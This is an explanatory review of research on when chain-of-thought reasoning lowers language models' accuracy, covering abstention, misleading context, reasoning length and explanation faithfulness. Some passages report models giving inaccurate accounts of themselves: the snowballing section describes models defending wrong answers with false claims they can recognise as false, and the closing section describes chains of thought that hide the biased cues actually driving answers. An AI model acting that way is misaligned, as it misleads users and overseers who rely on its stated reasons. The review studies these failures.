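People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction. The statements take the form "If A, then always B" and "A, but not B". On one large set of such pairs, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%. The researchers point out that the people in the original study had no training in logic, while a model's training text contains plenty of logic. But with a chain of thought, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost between four and eight points on the two largest sets.

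Another task shows two cups of different shapes, one with water in it, and asks how full the other must be for the water to reach both rims when the cups are tilted to the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Models have no experience of handling cups, so the researchers expected written reasoning to make little difference, and no model showed a significant one. The test had only 100 four-choice problems, and models scored 31 to 42%, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

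The last task is choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of statements about them. People had four seconds for each statement, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who were distracted, plausibly because they couldn't hold all the details in memory. A model has every statement in its input and can add up the good and bad points. When one apartment was clearly the best, a chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 87%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 43% to 20%, but this was a format error, since it often gave no answer after deliberating.

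The researchers developed these explanations partly after seeing the results, and they accept that their changes to the tasks may have removed the effect. They also checked whether using psychology to choose tasks had found larger losses in accuracy than choosing at random would. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues, and none had as large an average loss as their 50 results. This test overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and models tend to fail on the same ones. Still, studies of human deliberation seem a better place to look for losses than ordinary test sets.

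### Letters, beliefs and trick questions

Some newer models lose accuracy on tasks with no obvious human parallel. In *SyntaxBench*, reasoning hurt Qwen3.6-27B on one letter task, recognizing palindromes (strings that read the same backwards). With four worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Nearly all of the drop came from real palindromes, of which it recognized 363 out of 400 without reasoning and 309 with it.

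A model can check a palindrome in words by spelling out the string and comparing the letters, so the difficulty of doing this doesn't explain the loss. Format errors don't explain it either, because the program could read every answer. The paper suggests that when a model has nearly mastered a task, traces add variation that distorts more than it helps. But when the prompt had no worked examples, reasoning raised the score from 91.9% to 95.5%. The examples apparently showed only answers, without reasoning, so they may have led Qwen to cut its reasoning short, though the paper doesn't test this. The loss doesn't look general, since Gemma 4 31B didn't show it, but the study included no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

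Results are more mixed on questions about what people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* used three tests. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and questions about nested beliefs, such as where one person thinks another thinks an object is, with up to four layers. ToMATO is based on conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires and emotions. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and with reasoning.

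| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |

Only the Qwen rows compare the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped on ToMBench and hurt on ToMATO in every row, while on HiToM it helped in half the rows and hurt in the other half. Even when reasoning raises overall accuracy, a model can miss many questions that it gets right without reasoning. On HiToM's hardest questions, Qwen3-32B got 49 right only with reasoning and 39 right only without it.

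More reasoning lowered accuracy on HiToM. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest, although the setting made little difference on the other two tests. The researchers think long deliberation overwrites good first answers. They also think the answer options contribute, because the models often went through the list looking for support for each one. Removing the options raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9% and R1's from 54.9% to 69.1%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy without reasoning.

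Some of R1's wrong answers on HiToM may be traces that reached the output limit before giving an answer. The researchers generally limited output to 2,048 tokens, and these wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about that many tokens of English. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, far better than in either normal mode. Either the limit or long reasoning could explain this result, so the HiToM losses are weak evidence that reasoning itself makes models less accurate. The smaller losses on ToMATO are harder to attribute to the limit, because R1's wrong answers there were less concentrated among very long outputs.

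*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested newer and stronger models on trick questions, where the obvious answer is wrong. One question is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. Another is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. Thinking first might be expected to help on such questions, and reasoning did raise overall accuracy slightly, from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

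The effect varied widely across the 20 categories. Both models gained more than 25 points on questions about what a speaker really wants. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on everyday physics and 13.3 on negations and exceptions, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that turn on the scope of a word or phrase. Tang calls these losses an "overthinking paradox", in which a model initially favors the right answer but then reasons its way to a wrong one.

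The samples are too small to establish on which tasks accuracy falls. Each category has only five questions. The paper reports ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model and its percentages both fit three runs. If there were three, GPT-5.4's largest loss is four responses out of 15, and with 20 categories, some drops of this size could easily occur by chance. The overall gain from reasoning is also fragile. On a Chinese translation of the questions, Opus 4.6 without reasoning scored 83.3%, higher than any other model in either language, including Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

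### Questions that a model should decline

Some questions can't be answered as asked. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. A model should then abstain (not give a definite answer), for instance by asking for the weight or admitting that it doesn't know.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack essential information. For example, the researchers made GSM8K problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They then tested two reasoning models: a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5-32B. Compared with the ordinary models they were made from, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on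 average when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics, although they were better at the mathematics questions that do have answers. They often invented the missing information.

This comparison mixes the effect of the text with that of the training. In another experiment, researchers kept the model fixed, cutting off s1.1's reasoning after between 512 and 4,096 tokens and making it answer. With more reasoning, it was more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained on unanswerable ones about as often on one set of problems and less often on another. Allowing more reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

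The models seem to detect the problem at least to some extent, so the loss looks more like a tendency to answer anyway than a failure of detection. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the traces than in the final answers, although some of that doubt is routine, since s1.1 learned to question itself whatever the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems without stating this.

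Training is a likely reason. If only correct answers are rewarded, a model gets nothing for saying "I don't know" but gets some reward on average for a guess with a 10% chance of being right. In a series of Llama-based models published at successive stages of training, abstention got worse at the stage that used such rewards. Models can also keep reasoning when they should stop. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models abstained less reliably than people, and that their reasoning traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

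Studies that switch reasoning on and off in the same model mostly show the same tendency, with one large exception:

| Study | Models | Effect of turning reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| *Knowing When to Abstain* (January 2026) | Qwen models on medical questions | Slightly more accurate, slightly less likely to abstain |
| *UtilityBench* (October 2026) | Four models | More accurate on answerable questions, worse at refusing the others |
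| *DeclineCraft* (October 2026) | Six Qwen3 models, with retrieved documents | Correct abstention up 11.6 points on average |
| *DeclineCraft* (October 2026) | Seven other models, with retrieved documents | Correct abstention down 11.6 points on average |

The changes in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) are small enough to ignore in practice. The loss in *UtilityBench* (2026) matters more because it occurred in all four models, even though every prompt included a hint about refusing. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), the direction of the change depended on the model family, so reasoning does not always make a model less willing to abstain.

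When reasoning stops a model from abstaining, the model sometimes denies the question's premise instead of guessing. *DeclineCraft* separates admitting ignorance from denying the premise. In a paired test of the same 13 models, reasoning moved a net 8.6% of unanswerable questions from the first to the second. In these cases the model still doesn't give the requested answer, but it now states that the question is mistaken.

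These tests may also understate the effect of reasoning on open-ended questions. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that six models with reasoning switched off mostly gave just the answer to yes-or-no questions, but wrote out more reasoning for multiple-choice questions and the most for open-ended ones.

Instructions in the prompt can change the result. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) reported that a chain of thought improved abstention considerably when the prompt also gave the model an explicit option to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues got both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more by describing in the prompt when they should.

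### Does longer reasoning lead to more guessing?

A model may not have learned the answer to a factual question. Here too it can either guess or abstain, and reasoning can change which it does without improving its knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* gave 14 models more computation for closed-book questions and found that changes in hallucination mostly followed changes in how often the models tried to answer. Some models attempted more questions and hallucinated more, while others abstained more and hallucinated less without getting more answers right.

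Comparing the overall hallucination rates of different models doesn't reveal this effect, because the models also differ in their training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models trained first on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning were less prone to false answers than those trained with only one of the two.

Even for a single model, accuracy alone can hide a loss. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions with reasoning off and on, with these results:

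| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Reasoning on | 450 | 350 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 45%, but the share of attempted answers that are right falls from 67% to 56%. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*w*. Reasoning then adds 50 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so it pays only if

$$50 - 150w > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

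For a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, *w* is zero and the model should reason. For a question about a drug dose, a wrong answer probably does far more than a third as much harm as a right one does good, so the same model should answer directly. *UtilityBench* scores models this way under different penalties for error. Reasoning made all four models it tested more accurate on answerable questions but did not consistently improve their overall scores.

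## What happens when the text is false or too long?

An early mistake in a chain of thought can make the later steps that depend on it wrong too, and a longer chain has more steps where a mistake can happen. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.95, the errors are independent, and the model never corrects one. All *n* steps are then right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty.

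Correction makes an error-free chain much more likely. If the model corrects four out of five errors, only 1% of steps leave an error behind, and a chain of twenty steps ends without errors 82% of the time. The answer may also depend on only some of the steps. If it depends on five of the twenty, all five are right 77% of the time even without correction. Factual recall often doesn't depend on every step, and Gemini still answered many questions correctly after writing a false fact.

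On other tasks, the assumption of a constant error rate may be too optimistic. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested models on puzzles that require a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. A single wrong move normally ruins the solution. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that need ten moves and 34% of those that need 30. If its error rate per move were constant, it would have solved about 47% (0.78³) of the 30-move puzzles.

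The researchers propose that the error rate rises along the chain because the current state becomes harder to pick out as the text grows. If the rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, a chain of ten steps has about a 77% chance of having no errors and a chain of 30 about 34%, close to GPT-4o's results. They also found that an error at one step makes one at the next more likely. However, puzzles that need more moves are also harder to plan, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a longer chain. The researchers limit their argument to tasks that need exact tracking, and expect a chain of thought to keep helping with most school word problems, which take few steps.

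### A filter that let generated text through

A model could avoid much of this harm by ignoring bad text. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) found in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* that BERT could ignore text about the wrong subject but not generated text.

BERT answered fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, such as where a person was born, each with one of four kinds of passage. The generated passages came from a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on news. The retrieved passages came from a Wikipedia search, and the ideal ones were Wikipedia snippets already matched to the fact. The misplaced passages were ideal snippets for a different question of the same type, so they offered a plausible wrong answer.

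BERT learned in pretraining to predict whether one piece of text follows another. The last column shows how often it classified the passage and the question as belonging together, as a range over three sets of questions.

| Passage | Correct answers (%) | Judged to belong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | – |
| Misplaced | 30.0 | 10.4–14.0 |
| Generated | 29.0 | 95.1–97.0 |
| Retrieved | 42.8 | 88.9–93.1 |
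| Ideal | 63.6 | 94.5–99.3 |

Misplaced passages lowered BERT's score by only 0.5 points when a marker separated them from the question, but by 12.4 points without the marker. The researchers suggest that BERT makes little use of a passage that it judges not to belong. Misplaced passages hurt RoBERTa more. RoBERTa is a similar model that wasn't pretrained to judge whether passages belong together, so this result is consistent with the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it.

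Generated passages passed this filter because a language model had written them as continuations of the question, so they nearly always looked relevant, even when they were false.

The average loss was small because improved answers offset most of the worsened ones. On the biggest set of questions, generated passages improved 7.0% of BERT's answers and worsened 8.2%. Passages that contained the right answer improved more answers than they worsened (4.6% against 2.0%), while the other passages worsened more than they improved (6.2% against 2.5%). BERT's accuracy on birthplaces fell from 16.1% to 8.5%.

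### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

When the same model writes the text and the answer, an early mistake can also affect what it writes next. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question, 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

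ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began their answers with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%. They then defended their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

When the researchers asked the models about these claims again in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They call such claims snowballed hallucinations. They think the model writes them to stay consistent with its answer, even though it can recognize them as false. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the correct reply was usually "no", and a model that tends to say no would seem good at catching its own mistakes.

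The false claims can't have caused the wrong answers here, since the answers came first. Adding "Let's think step by step" made the models explain before answering, and errors fell sharply, to none on the questions about senators, at most 10% on those about primes and at most 30% on those about flights.

A false statement in a model's reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. In about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong even after reasoning, the reasoning contained a snowballed claim, which is a false claim that builds on an earlier mistake. In one response, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E, although the list had only two, and then invented a third. When asked separately, it could tell that this flight didn't exist.

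### Generated passages against retrieved ones

Models may also trust generated text over better evidence. The earlier *GenRead* paper found that generated and retrieved passages worked better together than either did alone, but *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) examines what happens when the two disagree.

The researchers took questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and gave the model one passage of each kind, about equal in length and in random order. They kept only questions for which exactly one of the passages led the model to the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had both passages and had written the generated one itself.

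| Model | Natural Questions, only generated right | Natural Questions, only retrieved right | TriviaQA, only generated right | TriviaQA, only retrieved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

Given both a generated and a retrieved passage, the models mostly followed the generated one, whether it was right or wrong. They did this even when a different model had written it, though the preference was usually strongest for their own text. When only the retrieved passage was right, Llama 2 7B followed the generated one about three times as often as the retrieved one. Better search hardly helped, since the ratio was still 2.7 when the researchers supplied the passage that the dataset marks as correct.

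The model still preferred generated passages when they contradicted its own knowledge, so agreement with that knowledge can't fully explain the preference. The researchers found two other causes. Generated passages resemble the question more closely than retrieved ones, and they are complete, while a search system cuts Wikipedia into pieces of about 100 words that may start or stop in the middle of a thought.

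GPT-4's preference for the generated passage was reasonable, since that passage was the right one in 59% of these conflicts on Natural Questions and 72% on TriviaQA. But GPT-4 got about 61% and 73% right overall, only slightly better than if it had always followed the generated passage, so it had almost no ability to tell when that passage was wrong. All four models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

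### The pull of words already in the input

Part of the problem may be that a language model tends to give words a higher probability once they have appeared in its input, even if they have nothing to do with the question. Researchers call this contextual entrainment, and it may be more basic than a judgement about which passage to trust. For example, "France" becomes a more likely answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?" after the input "Paris is part of France".

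Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, showed that the same happens with whole sentences, including false ones. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy on simple factual questions was 74.1% with no added text. It fell to 55.9% after a true statement about something else and to 46.5% after a false statement about the subject of the question.

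When each model was given its own earlier answer as context, average accuracy fell to 69.8%. The drop came from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, while the other five models gained 0.4 points on average. Entrainment alone can't explain Gemma's loss, because a model that simply repeated its earlier answer would score the same as before. Perhaps Gemma responded to the earlier answer instead of restating it, so the program that looked for the correct words didn't find them. This result is therefore poor evidence that rereading their own answers generally harms models. The evidence that false statements harm them is much stronger, since all six models lost at least 11 points when given false statements.

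Larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence from the input, but the sentence influenced their other responses more. Entrainment seems to depend on a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. Switching off 2 to 4% of the heads roughly halved the effect.

### Can reasoning models recover?

Reasoning models often go back over what they have written, so they might be expected to escape a bad start. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this by writing the beginning of the model's trace for it. They left the trace open, so that the model could carry on and change direction. The problems came from mathematics, science and programming, and the inserted thoughts were of four kinds:

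- **Uninformative:** rambling with no content, such as "Let me break this down step by step".
- **Irrelevant:** reasoning about an entirely different question.
- **Misdirecting:** reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Incorrect:** reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer.

The main tests used five versions of Qwen and Llama, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. When asked whether a thought was helpful, the larger models spotted irrelevant ones almost perfectly. But when the same thoughts were in their own traces, the accuracy of their answers fell sharply, by as much as 92% of its original value. Incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones also greatly reduced accuracy.

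Larger models weren't better at handling short irrelevant traces. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. They found similar trends in two other families of reasoning models.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after these short insertions. In 16 of the successes, the model detected that it was working on the wrong question, and in another nine it returned to the right one after the trace had ended. The other five answers were correct by chance. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. It rechecked its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but only the details of the wrong problem.

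Telling the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

These insertions are more severe than most errors a model makes by itself. A model rarely begins a mathematics problem by discussing an unrelated subject such as photosynthesis, and a full-length inserted thought has already reached a conclusion, leaving little to write except the answer. The tested models are also open ones from early 2025, mostly trained to imitate another model's traces. The test shows that a habit of writing "wait" doesn't guarantee recovery, but it doesn't measure how often current models recover from their own mistakes.

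A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes a study in which reflection during a trace mostly confirmed the model's first answer and rarely changed it. Training on traces with more reflection still helped, because it made the first answer more accurate.

### Misleading information from outside

The false text may instead come from a search result or a user. Reasoning could then help a model reject it or lead the model to build on it. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two modes of two small hybrid models on 6,828 multiple-choice questions from school subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short helpful, irrelevant and misleading snippets for each question, and the researchers put one or two of them before the question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

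| Text before the question | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Hunyuan-7B, off | Hunyuan-7B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| First misleading snippet | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Second misleading snippet | 74.3 | 77.3 | 63.5 | 68.6 |
| Both misleading snippets | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

Misleading snippets lowered the models' accuracy more when reasoning was on. When Qwen was given both snippets, its accuracy fell 19 points with reasoning and 11 without. The paper therefore calls reasoning a "double-edged sword". But a user who can't tell whether the information is reliable should care about the final accuracy, which was still higher with reasoning in every row except one, although the snippets removed most of reasoning's advantage.

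Some of the wrong answers may also be reasonable responses to the prompt. One misleading snippet defines a paradox as an exaggeration, and the question then asks which figure of speech a text contains. A model that takes the snippet as the definition to use will get the question wrong. A single helpful snippet undid most of the damage.

The models wrote more when the information was misleading, apparently to reconcile it with their stored knowledge. Long traces can therefore accompany wrong answers even if the length doesn't cause the errors.

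### More steps or harder steps

There is a simple reason to expect that chains can be too short as well as too long. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds another chance of error. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turned this into a formula. Take a sum with *T* additions, which a model works out in *N* equal steps. Let *M* stand for the model's capability, roughly the number of additions that it can manage in one step, and *σ* for the chance that it sets up a step wrongly. In the simplest version, leaving out a constant factor, its accuracy is

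$$A(N) = \left[(1-\sigma)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

The first factor is the chance of setting up a step correctly, and the second is the chance of then calculating it correctly. For a sum with 24 additions and *σ* = 0.02, the formula gives these accuracies in percent:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (*M* = 30) | 19.6 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 34.3 | 27.3 |
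| Stronger model (*M* = 60) | 58.8 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 52.2 | 41.1 |

Accuracy rises and then falls in both rows, and the stronger model does best with fewer steps. The formula also implies that harder problems need more steps. Like the example with 0.95, it has no term for repairing an error, so it probably overstates how much long chains reduce accuracy for models that check their work.

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on small transformers they trained to add. A special token set how many additions the model did per step, so the researchers could vary the length of the chain without changing the problem. On sums with 24 additions, one model got 96% right in 5 steps, 89% in 12 and 68% in 24. After reinforcement learning, the model produced the 5-step solutions by itself, although the reward depended only on the answer.

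Ordinary language models showed a similar pattern. On hard competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was most accurate with 14 steps, while the 72-billion-parameter version was most accurate with four. This comparison used only 30 questions per model. The 72-billion-parameter model was up to 40 points more accurate at its best length than at its longest, but choosing the best length after seeing the results exaggerates such a gap.

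*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) likewise found that, in several model families, the best length rises as tasks get harder and falls as models get more capable. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at a certain length across ten tasks that need logic or careful tracking. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives a best length that shrinks as models improve, but without Wu and colleagues' assumptions about errors, so that result does not depend on their exact formula.

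### Does length itself cause wrong answers?

Models usually write more about harder questions, which they also get wrong more often. So although *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong answers have longer traces, this doesn't show that shorter traces would be better. Length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty, though. In work that Hu and colleagues review, it often reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data.

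Comparing several traces for the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this on mathematics tests and found that, depending on the model, the shortest trace was on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random one, while the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate.

Even if a model's longer attempts at the same question are less accurate than its shorter ones, the extra length may not be the cause. Suppose a model gets stuck in half of its attempts at a question. When it doesn't get stuck, it finishes in 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. When it gets stuck, it needs 3,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time, but it would be right only 20% of the time if it had to answer after 1,000. Cutting the long attempts short would therefore make the model less accurate,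 even though they are less accurate than the short ones.

To separate the two, researchers have to change the length themselves. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models for different amounts of reasoning. They also sampled five answers per question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. One task began with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", followed by up to five distracting statements about probabilities and then a question about the number of fruits. The correct answer was always two.

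| Model | When asked to reason for longer | In answers that happened to be longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell by a similar amount |
| DeepSeek R1 | No such fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Fell slightly |

Asking Opus 4 for more reasoning lowered its accuracy, so the extra reasoning itself contributed to the errors. R1 had by far the largest drop in accuracy when its answers were naturally longer, but no drop when it was asked for more reasoning. Its long traces were probably those in which it had already begun treating the distractors as relevant. But the requests changed the actual length only moderately, so the test could have missed a smaller effect.

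The traces suggest how extra reasoning can mislead a model. Models often reached the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use every number in the prompt. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor of the real grades, and more on sleep and stress. This shift largely disappeared when the prompt included examples of other students with their grades.

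A question that looked familiar could also lead a model to attempt a complicated solution. The researchers wrote trivial questions in the style of famous paradoxes, such as one that gives the chance of a shared birthday in a room and then asks how many rooms there are. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because the distractors hid the resemblance to the paradox.

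Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make long reasoning fail, but on standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as the models reasoned longer. Other tests that control the amount of reasoning also give mixed results. More reasoning effort lowered o3's score on stories about nested beliefs, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored higher at maximum effort than at high effort on mathematics, programming and factual recall.

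The abandoned attempts in a long trace may explain its errors better than its length does. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) studied ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems and measured the share of steps that belonged to attempts the model later abandoned. This share predicted wrong answers more consistently than the trace's length or the amount of checking in it. Removing the abandoned attempts from the traces raised accuracy significantly. A wrong idea can therefore hurt a model's answer even after the model gives up on it, because the idea remains in the model's input.

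## Does the explanation show why the model gave its answer?

An explanation can be true to its source, support the answer, or be faithful, and none of these guarantees the others. It is true to its source if it states the passage or the facts correctly. It supports the answer if a reader who accepts the explanation would have to accept the answer too. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A reader can check the first two by comparing texts, but faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model.

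Ye and Durrett report two InstructGPT answers whose explanations failed in different ways. Asked which of two men was older, the model correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then answered "George Atzerodt", which those dates contradict. Asked about the length of a manga series, it gave 64 in both its explanation and its answer, but the passage gave that figure for a different series. This explanation supported the answer even though it was false. It may still have been faithful to how the model got its answer, if the model took the number from the wrong paragraph.

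### Explanations of a given text

Ye and Durrett tested explanations on three sets of 250 questions. In the synthetic set, the model reads short statements, such as that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, and must say who hangs out with a student. In AdvHotpot, it needs facts from two paragraphs but is also given two misleading paragraphs. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

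The table gives accuracy in percent when the worked examples in the prompt had no explanations, explanations before the answers, or explanations after them. OPT is an open model from Meta about the size of GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 is a stronger model related to InstructGPT.

| Questions | Model | No explanation | Explain-then-predict | Predict-then-explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | OPT | 40.5 | 29.6 | 40.2 |
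| Synthetic | GPT-3 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
| Synthetic | InstructGPT | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| Synthetic | text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| AdvHotpot | OPT | 49.7 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| AdvHotpot | GPT-3 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 48.7 |
| AdvHotpot | InstructGPT | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| AdvHotpot | text-davinci-002 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| e-SNLI | OPT | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| e-SNLI | GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
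| e-SNLI | InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| e-SNLI | text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three datasets by explaining first. On the synthetic questions, it gained 15 points when it explained first and 9 points when it answered first, so a good part of the 15-point gain may come from reading the explanations in the prompt rather than writing its own. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. On e-SNLI, text-davinci-002's accuracy when explaining first had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across different choices of worked examples, which is more than its gain.

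The explanations often supported the answer while misstating the passage. When InstructGPT explained first on AdvHotpot, 91% of its explanations supported its answer, but only 80% were true to the passage. When it answered first on the synthetic questions, 95% supported its answer and only 52% were true to the passage. But when OPT explained first on the synthetic questions, 77% of its explanations were true to the passage and only 47% supported its answer. OPT often copied correct statements and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which may be why explaining first hurt its performance.

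### A false explanation as a warning sign

A false explanation usually came with a wrong answer. When InstructGPT answered the synthetic questions first, the answer and the explanation were both right or both wrong in 90% of cases. Logic nearly guarantees this agreement, because the explanations almost always supported the answers, and on these questions an answer that follows from true statements is correct. A wrong answer therefore almost always came with a false explanation. When InstructGPT explained first, fewer explanations supported the answer, and the agreement fell to 67%.

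Ye and Durrett used this to correct InstructGPT's answers. For the synthetic questions, a program went through the model's five most likely answers and chose the first whose explanation used only statements from the passage. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

The other two sets don't allow such an exact check, so the researchers counted shared words. For e-SNLI, if *E* is the set of words in the explanation and *P* the set of words in the first sentence, the score is

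$$v = \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}$$

They then trained a small linear model to adjust InstructGPT's answer probabilities using *v*. With 128 labelled examples, this raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. An adjustment that used only the probabilities reached 65.4%. On AdvHotpot, a similar score helped to rank answers by how far to trust them, which raised the average accuracy over all possible cut-offs from 64.4% to 68.8%.

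Word counts are a crude test of truth, since writing 64 instead of 24 changes only one word. The method also doesn't need faithful explanations. In the answer-first experiments, the explanation didn't help produce the answer, but it was still good evidence of whether the answer was right.

### Hints that the chain doesn't mention

Testing faithfulness is harder because nobody can read a model's real reasons directly from its network. One approach is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this with biased worked examples. For instance, if the right answer to every example is (A), a model may pick (A) for the new question too. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the answers followed the bias, but the chains of thought gave other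 reasons and never mentioned the biased examples.

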